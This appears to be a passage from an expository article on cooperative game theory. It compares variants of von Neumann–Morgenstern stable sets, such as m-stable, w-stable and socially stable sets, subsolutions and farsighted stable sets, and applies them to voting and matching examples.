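Peris and Subiza (2012), in *M-stability*, complain that some repairs can select dominated alternatives even when undominated ones exist. This objection also applies to the original definition, which selects c in the chain although b dominates c and nothing dominates a. In *A reformulation of von Neumann–Morgenstern stability* (Peris and Subiza, 2013), they compare their own notion, m-stability, with earlier ones. A non-empty set V is m-stable if

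- whenever one member of V reaches another, the second also reaches the first, and
- no alternative outside V reaches a member of V.

The second condition requires V to contain everything that reaches any of its members. The first requires all those alternatives to belong to the same component as the member they reach. So the m-stable sets are the top components and their unions, and at least one always exists. With k top components there are 2ᵏ − 1 m-stable sets, the largest of which is the Schwartz set.

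In the chain, {a} is the only m-stable set. In both the four-cycle and the voting example, the only m-stable set contains all four alternatives. An m-stable set can therefore contain every alternative, even when some dominate others.

The second condition protects members from objections but does not require excluded alternatives to be dominated. If a and b are the only alternatives and neither dominates the other, then {a}, {b} and {a, b} are all m-stable. The set {a} excludes b even though nothing dominates b. Every non-empty subset of the core is m-stable, since no chain leads to an undominated alternative. M-stable sets therefore fail the requirement, mentioned at the start, that a generalisation of the core should contain it.

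Subiza and Peris (2014), in *A solution for general exchange markets with indivisible goods*, add a rule for choosing among m-stable sets. It takes the m-stable sets with the fewest members, then keeps those alternatives in their union that reach the most others. One of their examples has three owners, each with one good:

| Owner | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 | good 2, then good 1, then good 3 |
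| 2 | goods 1 and 3 equally, then good 2 |
| 3 | good 2, then good 3, then good 1 |

Owner 2 can swap with owner 1 or owner 3 and likes the two swaps equally. Suppose a group can replace an allocation by exchanging its own goods if at least one member gains and none loses. Then each swap dominates the other. If 1 and 2 have swapped, 2 can swap with 3 instead, which helps 3 and leaves 2 no worse off, and the reverse move works the same way. Each swap also dominates every other allocation, and none of those allocations dominates either swap. Under the original definition, each swap is a stable set by itself. M-stability instead selects a single set containing both swaps, so the owners still have to decide which swap to make.

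### W-stable sets

Because m-stable sets can lack internal stability and fail to discriminate, Han and Van Deemen (2016), in *On the solution of w-stable sets*, altered the conditions again. A non-empty set V is w-stable if

- no member of V reaches another member, and
- whenever an outside alternative reaches a member of V, that member also reaches it.

The second condition requires every member of V to lie in a top component, and the first allows at most one member from each. Any single member of a top component forms a w-stable set by itself, so a w-stable set always exists. If the top components have n₁, …, nₖ members, there are (n₁ + 1) × … × (nₖ + 1) − 1 w-stable sets, because V can include any one member or none from each component but cannot be empty.

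On the chain, the only w-stable set is {a}, and on the other two relations each single alternative is w-stable. No alternative in a w-stable set dominates another member, so the set excludes at least one alternative whenever R contains any dominance. *A topological characterization of the existence of w-stable sets* (Andrikopoulos and Sampanis, 2024) reports the stronger claim that w-stable sets are proper subsets of X for every relation. This fails when no alternative dominates any other, because X itself is then w-stable.

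A w-stable set need not dominate the alternatives it excludes, even through a chain. If none of ten candidates dominates another, any one of them forms a w-stable set, and the other nine are excluded for no reason. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's second condition, external stability, was meant to rule this out. We can restore a weak version of it by requiring that some member of the set V reach each excluded alternative through a chain. V must then contain a member of every top component, which makes it a generalized stable set. Han and Van Deemen instead propose a procedure for selecting the more desirable w-stable sets.

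### Socially stable sets

Delver and Monsuur (2001), in *Stable sets and standards of behaviour*, keep the original external stability and relax only the internal condition. A set V is socially stable if

- whenever a chain made up entirely of members of V leads from one member to another, such a chain also leads back, and
- some member of V dominates each alternative outside V.

The repair combines both approaches, since its first condition uses the transitive closure of dominance inside V and its second uses R itself. Every stable set is socially stable because none of its elements dominates another, so it contains no dominance chains. If R is acyclic, no chain can return to its starting point, so the first condition reduces to internal stability and the only socially stable set is the stable set. In the chain example, this set is {a, c}.

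A small change to the construction in Richardson's theorem shows that a socially stable set always exists. We accept a top component whole instead of splitting it into two sides, so odd cycles cause no trouble. We then delete everything outside it that its members dominate, and repeat with the remaining alternatives. Within an accepted component, chains of domination run both ways between any two members. Members of different accepted components do not dominate each other, for the same reasons as in Richardson's theorem. Every deleted alternative has a dominator in the set.

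The four-cycle has three socially stable sets: {a, c}, {b, d} and the full set. The first two are proper subsets of the third, whereas an ordinary stable set can never strictly contain another. The definition keeps the two ordinary stable sets but adds a solution that excludes no alternatives.

In the voting example, the socially stable sets are {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} and the full set. The first is the uncovered set. The second qualifies because b, c and d form a cycle and d dominates a. It contains b even though every voter prefers a, which it leaves out. The earlier proof that a majority stable set never contains such an alternative does not extend to socially stable sets, because its last step fails. Since d beats a and everyone prefers a to b, d must beat b. That would violate internal stability, but the relaxed condition allows it because b beats c and c beats d.

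### Subsolutions and the supercore

Alvin Roth's 1976 proposal keeps internal stability and instead allows some alternatives to remain undecided. Any internally stable set S divides X into three parts: S itself, the set D(S) of alternatives that S dominates, and the set P(S) of all the others. S is stable exactly when P(S) is empty. As Iñarra and Larrea describe it, S is a subsolution if it is internally stable and

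- no member of P(S) dominates a member of S, and
- each member of P(S) has a dominator in P(S).

Roth's own definition of a subsolution uses U(S) = X ∖ D(S), the set of alternatives that S does not dominate. A stable set satisfies V = U(V), while a subsolution is an internally stable set that satisfies S = U(U(S)). The second equation means that S contains an alternative x if and only if S dominates every alternative that dominates x.

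Every stable set is a subsolution, but subsolutions also exist when stable sets do not. The earlier relation on a million alternatives lost its stable set when we added an unconnected three-cycle. The original stable set is still a subsolution of the enlarged relation, with only the three new alternatives undecided.

The supercore is the intersection of all subsolutions and is itself a subsolution. On a finite set, one can find it by running the procedure for acyclic relations until every remaining alternative is dominated by one that remains. The accepted alternatives form the supercore. The remaining ones are undecided, and they meet Roth's conditions because none of them dominates an accepted alternative. This proves that every finite relation has a subsolution, though it may be empty.

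If every outcome is dominated at the start, the procedure accepts nothing. As Young, Kohan Marzagão and Murphy (2019) note in *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory*, Roth showed that the supercore is empty exactly when the core is. It is therefore empty in the three-person majority game, for which von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition gives many solutions. Lucas's ten-player game has a non-empty core, and so a non-empty supercore, but no stable set. Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation applies the same structure to arguments that attack one another. Young and colleagues show that its "complete extensions" are the subsolutions and its "grounded extension" is the supercore.

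On the chain, the only subsolution is {a, c}. The four-cycle has three: {a, c}, {b, d} and the empty set. In the voting example only the empty set qualifies, so the theory leaves all four alternatives undecided.

Under majority dominance, a subsolution never contains an alternative that everyone ranks below some other alternative. The earlier proof for stable sets still works, because the only alternatives the set has to dominate are those that dominate one of its members, and a subsolution dominates all of these.

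### The repairs compared

The table lists every solution that each definition gives for the three relations.

| Definition | Chain | Four-cycle | Voting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable set | {a, c} | {a, c}; {b, d} | None |
| Generalized stable set | {a} | {a}; {b}; {c}; {d} | {a}; {b}; {c}; {d} |
| Extended stable set | {a, c} | {a}; {b}; {c}; {d} | {a}; {b}; {c}; {d} |
| Schwartz set | {a} | {a, b, c, d} | {a, b, c, d} |
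| M-stable set | {a} | {a, b, c, d} | {a, b, c, d} |
| W-stable set | {a} | {a}; {b}; {c}; {d} | {a}; {b}; {c}; {d} |
| Socially stable set | {a, c} | {a, c}; {b, d}; {a, b, c, d} | {a, c, d}; {b, c, d}; {a, b, c, d} |
| Subsolution | {a, c} | {a, c}; {b, d}; empty set | Empty set |
| Supercore | {a, c} | Empty set | Empty set |

Generalized and w-stable sets look identical here because each relation has only one top component. With two unconnected alternatives, the only generalized stable set contains both, while either one alone is also w-stable. M-stable sets would differ from the Schwartz set in the same way.

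### Which properties can be had together?

An ideal repair would always give a non-empty solution, give only one, exclude something whenever there is dominance, and agree with the original wherever the original works. No definition based only on R can meet even the first three requirements. In a three-cycle, renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the relation unchanged, so a unique solution must also stay unchanged. It must then contain either all three alternatives, which violates the third requirement, or none, which violates the first.

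Agreement with the original also conflicts with uniqueness, because the four-cycle has two stable sets. The conflict disappears if we ask for agreement only on acyclic relations, where the stable set is unique. We can then have any two of the other three properties:

- Extended stable sets always exist and always exclude something when there is dominance, but there may be several.
- The union of all extended stable sets always exists and is unique, but it contains every member of each accepted component and so may exclude nothing.
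- The supercore is unique and leaves out at least one alternative of every dominated pair, but it may be empty.

A rule that uses stable sets whenever they exist and, say, the Schwartz set otherwise would agree fully with the original definition, but its choices would depend on irrelevant alternatives. It selects {a, c} from the chain alone. If we add an unconnected three-cycle, no stable set exists, so the rule switches to the Schwartz set and drops c, even though the relation among a, b and c has not changed. Extended and socially stable sets avoid this because they treat unconnected parts of a relation separately. Both keep c and add only a choice from the three-cycle.

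Subiza and Peris (2012) point out in *Stability versus rationality in choice functions* that familiar voting rules such as the top cycle, the uncovered set and the minimal covering set are not stable in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. No rule can be stable in a tournament without a Condorcet winner, because such a tournament has no stable set. They propose a weaker notion, c-stability, which is closely related to the admissible set and so to the Schwartz set.

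In the voting example, every definition in the table that gives a non-empty solution allows b in at least one of its solutions. These definitions all rely on chains of dominance, and they give the chain from b to c to d to a as much weight as the unanimous preference for a over b. The uncovered set excludes b because a dominates both b and everything that b dominates. But the uncovered set can differ from the stable set on acyclic relations. In the three-element chain, where a dominates b and b dominates c, Miller's version of covering has b covering c, but a does not cover b because a does not dominate c. The uncovered set is {a, b}, while the stable set is {a, c}. Gillies's version gives {a, c} here, but on the earlier four-element chain it gives {a, c, d}, which includes d even though c dominates it.

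## Does the definition describe what farsighted players would do?

A stable set can contain an outcome that farsighted players would abandon, because ordinary dominance accounts for only one move. Game theorists have therefore applied the two stability conditions to dominance through sequences of moves. The results depend on what a coalition can impose on other players and on what it expects them to do next.

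### Harsanyi's objection

Suppose c dominates b and b dominates a, with no other dominance. The stable set is {a, c}. It contains a even though b dominates a, because b is outside the set. If a coalition moved from a to b, another coalition would then replace b with c. In *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition* (1974), the economist John Harsanyi objected that the definition ignores such indirect routes. If the first coalition prefers c to a, the second move does not deter it, and it can move to b in order to reach c.

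Korpela, Lombardi and Saulle (2023), in *Implementation in vNM stable sets*, give an example with two players. Player 2 can move from a to b, and player 1 can then move from b to c. Player 1 likes c best and a least, while player 2 likes b and c equally and prefers both to a. The stable set contains a, even though player 2 gains by moving to b whether or not player 1 then moves to c.

The original reasoning does work when the first coalition prefers a to c, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the two players does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Suppose only one player at a time can change strategy. A player could gain by defecting from mutual cooperation, but the other would then defect too, leaving both worse off. The ordinary stable set contains mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suzuki and Muto (2000),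 in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, find that it stays the same when the players look ahead.

The transitive closure cannot distinguish between these cases because it counts every chain of dominance, whether or not the coalition that starts the chain prefers the final outcome to the initial one.

### Two forms of indirect dominance

Harsanyi proposed two relations that take the final outcome into account. Both use a sequence of outcomes x⁰, x¹, …, xᵏ that starts at x and ends at y, with a coalition Sⱼ making the move from xʲ⁻¹ to xʲ. In the loose form, y indirectly dominates x if, at every step,

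- Sⱼ can bring about xʲ, and
- every member of Sⱼ prefers the final outcome y to xʲ⁻¹.

The strict form also requires every member of Sⱼ to prefer xʲ to xʲ⁻¹, so that each move benefits the players who make it immediately as well as in the end. The loose form lets players accept a temporary loss. A one-step sequence is ordinary dominance in either form.

If the first coalition in the three-outcome example prefers c to a, then c indirectly dominates a in both forms, and {c} becomes the only stable set. Korpela and colleagues also discuss a mixed definition, which uses indirect dominance for internal stability but ordinary dominance for external stability. No set satisfies this mixed definition in the example. The set {a, c} is not internally stable, and {c} is not externally stable because c dominates a only indirectly.

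Harsanyi supported the objection with a model of bargaining in which a stable set consists of the proposals that end the bargaining once made. The original stable sets reappear in this model if the players adopt strategies meant to discourage anyone from exploiting indirect dominance. That is a possible defence of the original definition, but it assumes that the accepted standard of behaviour includes such strategies.

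In some games, looking ahead makes no difference. In a pillage game, a coalition can impose a new division of wealth if it is more powerful than the players who would lose. Ray and Vohra assume that players resist a move if they would eventually lose from it, even if the move itself does not hurt them. The coalition that moves first must then be stronger than all the eventual losers, so it could have imposed the final division at once. Kimya (2022), in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance*, shows that if direct and indirect dominance coincide and there are no infinite chains, exactly one farsighted stable set exists.

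### Lucas's game with foresight

Lucas's ten-player game has no stable set because members of three regions, E₁, E₃ and E₅, dominate one another in an endless ascent, and the core cannot dominate any of them directly. Diamantoudi and Xue show that the core dominates all of them indirectly, even in the strict form. The following sequence is an example:

| Imputation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
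|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in E₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| End, in the core | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Players 1, 4, 7 and 9 make the first move, since together they can secure the 2 that the middle imputation gives them. The five odd-numbered players then make the second move, securing 4 and taking 0.8 each. Player 4 loses in the second move but ends with 0.2 instead of 0, so joining the first move was worthwhile.

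Under the strict form, the game has exactly one stable set. It consists of the core and all other imputations that the core does not dominate, that give each of the five pairs a total of 1, and that give 1 to player 7, to player 9, or to each of players 1, 3 and 5.

Under the loose form there are several stable sets, and one of them contains only the final imputation in the table. In any other imputation, some player gets less than in this one and can move to an imputation that gives them 0 and the other nine players 5/9 each. All five odd-numbered players then have less than 0.8, so they take 0.8 each. Slightly different final imputations also form stable sets on their own. Diamantoudi and Xue left open whether stable sets always exist under indirect dominance.

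### What can a coalition impose on outsiders?

The first move in that argument is suspicious because a single player, who can secure nothing alone, decides that nine others will receive 5/9 each. The definition permits this because von Neumann and Morgenstern's dominance limits only what the moving coalition receives. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, point out that the freedom to set outsiders' payoffs is harmless when there is only one move, since those payoffs do not affect whether the coalition gains. In a longer sequence, they determine who will want to move next.

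Take the earlier three-player game in which a single player can secure 0, any two can secure 3, and all three can secure 6. Under the loose form, (1, 1, 4) is a stable set by itself. For example, it indirectly dominates (2, 2, 2) through the following moves:

1. Player 3 moves to (6, 0, 0).
2. Player 2 moves to (0, 0, 6).
3. Players 1 and 2 move to (1, 1, 4).

Every player who moves prefers (1, 1, 4) to the imputation they leave. But in the second move, player 2 acts alone and transfers the whole 6 from player 1 to player 3.

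The equal division (2, 2, 2), by contrast, indirectly dominates nothing. A pair would need 4 to secure it but can secure only 3, and a single player would need 2 but can secure 0. All three together can secure it, but they cannot all gain by moving there from another imputation, because every imputation adds up to 6. Ray and Vohra cite a more general theorem by Sylvain Béal and two colleagues. If some coalition short of the full group can secure a positive amount, every stable set under the loose form consists of one imputation. That imputation is never in the interior of the core, which contains the divisions that seem safest because they give every smaller coalition strictly more than it can secure.

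Ray and Vohra's correction replaces imputations with states. A state specifies which coalitions have formed and how each divides what it can secure. When a coalition moves, it chooses its own division, but coalitions that lose no members to it stay together and keep their payoffs. A farsighted stable set is a set of states that is internally and externally stable under the loose form of indirect dominance.

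Now (2, 2, 2) can indirectly dominate (1, 1, 4). Player 1 leaves the full group and gets 0. Players 2 and 3 have only 3 between them, so at least one of them gets less than 2 and also leaves. Everyone is then alone and gets 0, so all three gain by forming the full group again and dividing the 6 equally.

Ray and Vohra show that the states with a given payoff division u form a farsighted stable set if and only if u is separable. An efficient division u is separable if, whenever some non-overlapping coalitions can each secure what u gives them and at least one player is left out, some coalition among the remaining players can also secure what u gives it.

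To see why separability is enough, start from a state with other payoffs. Players who would gain under u leave their coalitions one at a time, until all who would still gain are alone. The coalitions of everyone else already receive at least what u gives them, so they could secure those amounts. By separability, some of the players who are alone can form a coalition that secures their part of u. Repeating this step leads to u. (If everyone would gain, they can form the coalitions needed for u directly.)

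Every separable division is in the core, if players may remain in separate coalitions. Every division in the interior of the core is separable. In the three-player game, the interior consists of the imputations that give each player less than 3. The imputation (3, 3, 0) is in the core but is not separable, because players 1 and 3 can secure their joint 3 but player 2 cannot secure 3 alone. If players 1 and 3 already have 3 and 0, neither gains by letting player 2 join them.

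Ray and Vohra show that this game has no other farsighted stable sets, given a mild assumption about what happens to the players a departing coalition leaves behind. The game has infinitely many farsighted stable sets, each containing a single payoff division, whereas its only stable set under the ordinary definition is the whole core. Players who look ahead would therefore not need a range of acceptable divisions, but the theory does not determine which one they would settle on.

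In Lucas's game, the division that gives each odd-numbered player 0.9 and each even-numbered player 0.1 is separable, so it forms a farsighted stable set. The only coalitions that receive no more than they can secure are the five pairs and groups made up of them, and setting aside some but not all of the pairs always leaves another. The division that gives odd-numbered players 0.8 each and even-numbered players 0.2 each is not separable, because the odd-numbered players can secure their total of 4 while the even-numbered players can secure nothing. One of the stable sets that Diamantoudi and Xue found is therefore no longer stable once coalitions cannot dictate outsiders' payoffs.

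A farsighted stable set can also contain several divisions. In the three-person majority game, the symmetric solution is farsighted stable. It consists of the three divisions in which two players get ½ each and the third gets nothing. No other division in the set gives either of the two more than ½, so neither will start a move towards one, and the third player can do nothing alone.

Without side payments, a farsighted stable set may not exist. The three roommates from the earlier example have none, because their three-cycle remains even when they are farsighted. Ray and Vohra conjectured in 2013 that every game with side payments has a farsighted stable set, but their 2015 article left the question open.

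### Matching with foresight

In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching* (2011), Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote prove that in one-to-one matching with strict preferences, a set of matchings is farsightedly stable if and only if it consists of a single core matching.

A core matching M indirectly dominates every other matching. If a firm and worker are together in the other matching but not in M, at least one of them prefers M, because otherwise they would both want to leave M for each other. A partner who prefers M ends the partnership. After all such partnerships have ended, the pairs in M form, and both partners gain because each was alone. The harder part of the proof shows that no farsighted stable set contains a matching outside the core.

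Mauleon and colleagues use an example of Lars Ehlers's to show how much this can change. With firms and workers in place of men and women, the rankings are as follows, and everyone would rather stay unmatched than accept a partner who is not listed:

| Firm | Acceptable workers, best first | Worker | Acceptable firms, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | w₁, w₂ | w₁ | f₂, f₃ |
| f₂ | w₂, w₃ | w₂ | f₃, f₁ |
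| f₃ | w₃, w₁ | w₃ | f₁, f₂ |

In one market of firms and workers, the core contains only the matching in which everyone gets their second choice. The ordinary stable set also contains the matching in which every firm gets its first choice, although every worker would then rather be unemployed. The core matching does not dominate this one directly, because no firm would gain from the change. But farsighted workers would quit, expecting the firms to rehire them under the core matching. The stable set also includes the reverse case, in which every worker gets their first choice and every firm would rather hire nobody. Farsighted firms would leave that matching in the same way.

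In the earlier market with four firms and four workers, the ordinary stable set had five matchings, M₁ to M₅. With foresight, there are three stable sets, {M₁}, {M₂} and {M₃}, each containing one core matching. Each core matching indirectly dominates the other two, so no two can be in the same set. It is odd to call a matching stable on its own when two others dominate it. Mauleon and colleagues reply that after any departure from a core matching, there is a sequence of moves back to it. People who expect those moves would be deterred from leaving, but they could just as reasonably expect to stay at the core matching they move to.

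Recent work also considers markets in which only some participants look ahead. *Do stable outcomes survive in marriage problems* reports that if only one side of the market is farsighted, the only core matching that can be in a stable set is the one that side likes best, and sometimes even that matching is excluded. *Existence of myopic-farsighted stable sets in matching markets* (2026) proves that a suitably defined stable set exists for one-to-one markets with any mixture of farsighted and short-sighted participants.

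Some markets where couples look for jobs together also have no farsighted stable set of any size. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (Atay and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in markets with couples, a single matching is a farsighted stable set exactly when it is stable in the usual sense, meaning that nobody wants to leave it.

### The largest consistent set

Indirect dominance assumes that coalitions are optimistic. A coalition moves if at least one sequence of moves leads to an outcome it prefers, even if other sequences lead to worse ones. Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) instead studies cautious coalitions, which don't move if doing so might leave some member no better off.

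A set K of outcomes is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes x from which every possible move is deterred. A coalition S's move from x to y is deterred if K contains an outcome z that is either y itself or indirectly dominates y, and at least one member of S does not prefer z to x. The largest consistent set is the consistent set that contains all the others.

Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, show how optimism and caution can each give the wrong answer. Suppose player 1 can move from a to b, and player 2 can then end the game by moving from b to c or d. Player 1 prefers c to a and a to d. Player 2 prefers both c and d to b.

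| Player 2's favourite | Would player 1 leave a? | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | No | {c, d} | {a, c, d} |
| c | Yes | {c, d} | {a, c, d} |

Neither the farsighted stable set nor the largest consistent set requires player 2 to make the best available move. The farsighted stable set always excludes a because player 1 hopes to reach c, even when player 2 would choose d. Under the largest consistent set, fear of d is enough to keep player 1 at a, so a is always included, even if player 2 would choose c.

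The expectations behind a solution can also contradict one another. Suppose player 1 can move from a to c, player 2 can move from b to c, and player 3 can move from c to either d or e. Player 1 gains only if player 3 chooses e, and player 2 gains only if player 3 chooses d. The farsighted stable set {d, e} excludes both a and b, so player 1 must expect e while player 2 expects d. The largest consistent set {a, b, d, e} includes both a and b, which requires player 1 to expect d while player 2 expects e.

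Dutta and Vohra therefore assume that all players share one expectation about which move follows each outcome. In this example, the result is {a, d, e} if the players expect player 3 to choose d, and {b, d, e} if they expect e. Dutta and Vohra also require that a coalition not choose a move if another available move would be better for all its members. Ray and Vohra studied a similar requirement in 2019, but *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a key lemma in their proof and a further condition under which the lemma holds.

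Existence is easier to guarantee when players are cautious. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that every game with side payments has a non-empty largest consistent set. But the set can be so large that it rules out almost nothing. *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* (Chander, 2015) shows that if the core is empty, the largest consistent set contains every imputation that gives each player more than they could get alone. In the three-person majority game, it therefore contains every division in which all three players get something.

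The largest consistent set is more useful for ruling out outcomes. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, studies processes in which coalitions' moves form an equilibrium and may depend on earlier moves. Such processes exist, and they stop only at outcomes in the largest consistent set.

### Farsighted voters

Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, applies similar caution to voting but looks only one step beyond the proposed change. A voter who prefers b to a may still vote against b if a majority could then replace b with something the voter likes less than a. The stability set contains every alternative that no majority would vote to replace when its members reason this way. Rubinstein compares this to a legislature in which the lower house decides whether to replace a with b, and an upper house with the same preferences can then change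 b to c.

In the Condorcet cycle, the three voters rank the alternatives a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, but b could then replace c, because b beats c, and voter 3 likes b less than a. Voter 3 therefore refuses to support replacing a with c, and a is stable. The same reasoning applies to b and c, so the stability set contains all three.

With finitely many alternatives and no ties in the voters' rankings, the stability set is never empty. Let a be an alternative beaten by the fewest others, and suppose b beats a. At least as many alternatives beat b as beat a. Since b beats a but not itself, some c must beat b without beating a. If everyone in the majority for b also preferred c to a, then c would beat a. So someone in that majority prefers a to c and will vote against replacing a with b.

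In the earlier example with rankings a b c d, d a b c and c d a b, the stability set is {a, c, d}. It excludes b, which every voter ranks below a. Voters 2 and 3 can safely replace b with a, because only d beats a, and both voters prefer d to b.

But the stability set can include an alternative that everyone ranks below another. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives, from best to worst, as c d b a e, d e b a c and e c b a d. Everyone prefers b to a, but all three voters reject a change to b because c, d and e each beat b, and every voter ranks one of them below a. Changes from a to c, d or e also fail, because each needs the support of a voter who fears the next change. Rubinstein acknowledges that this caution can be misplaced. In this example, c, d and e also beat a, so keeping a does not protect the voters from the outcomes they fear.

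### Stable sets as beliefs

Nisan interprets a stable set as the set of outcomes that all players consider plausible. In this interpretation, the players consider one imputation at a time, and any dissatisfied coalition can replace it with one that dominates it. The imputation that nobody replaces determines the payoffs. External stability depends on the assumption that a coalition would not bother to move to an implausible outcome.

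Harsanyi's objection applies to that assumption. In the example with c above b and b above a, a coalition may move to b, even though b is implausible, because it expects to go on to c. A set of plausible final outcomes does not include what players expect to happen after each move, so we cannot tell from it whether they would stop at b or continue to c. Dutta and Vohra's expectations supply this information.

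Nisan uses beliefs to address a different problem, which is that Lucas's game has no stable set. The players cannot consistently share one view of which of players 1, 3 and 5 will end up with the loss, so Nisan lets them disagree. Each player has a set of imputations they consider plausible and a view of what everyone would believe if any given imputation were under consideration. Player 1 might accept a loss in E₁ because they expect player 3 to refuse the loss in E₃. That belief depends on what player 3 would think about player 5, and so on without end.

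Nisan sketches a proof that consistent beliefs of this kind always exist. The proof begins with the procedure for acyclic relations, which leaves only imputations that are each dominated by another remaining one. Players can then hold different beliefs about these imputations, justified by what they believe about the other players.

However, this approach rules out very little. In some games, a player can consistently regard any single imputation as the only plausible one, provided the player thinks the other players are badly mistaken. Nisan suggests studying players whose beliefs about one another are approximately correct, which would require replacing sets of plausible outcomes with probabilities.
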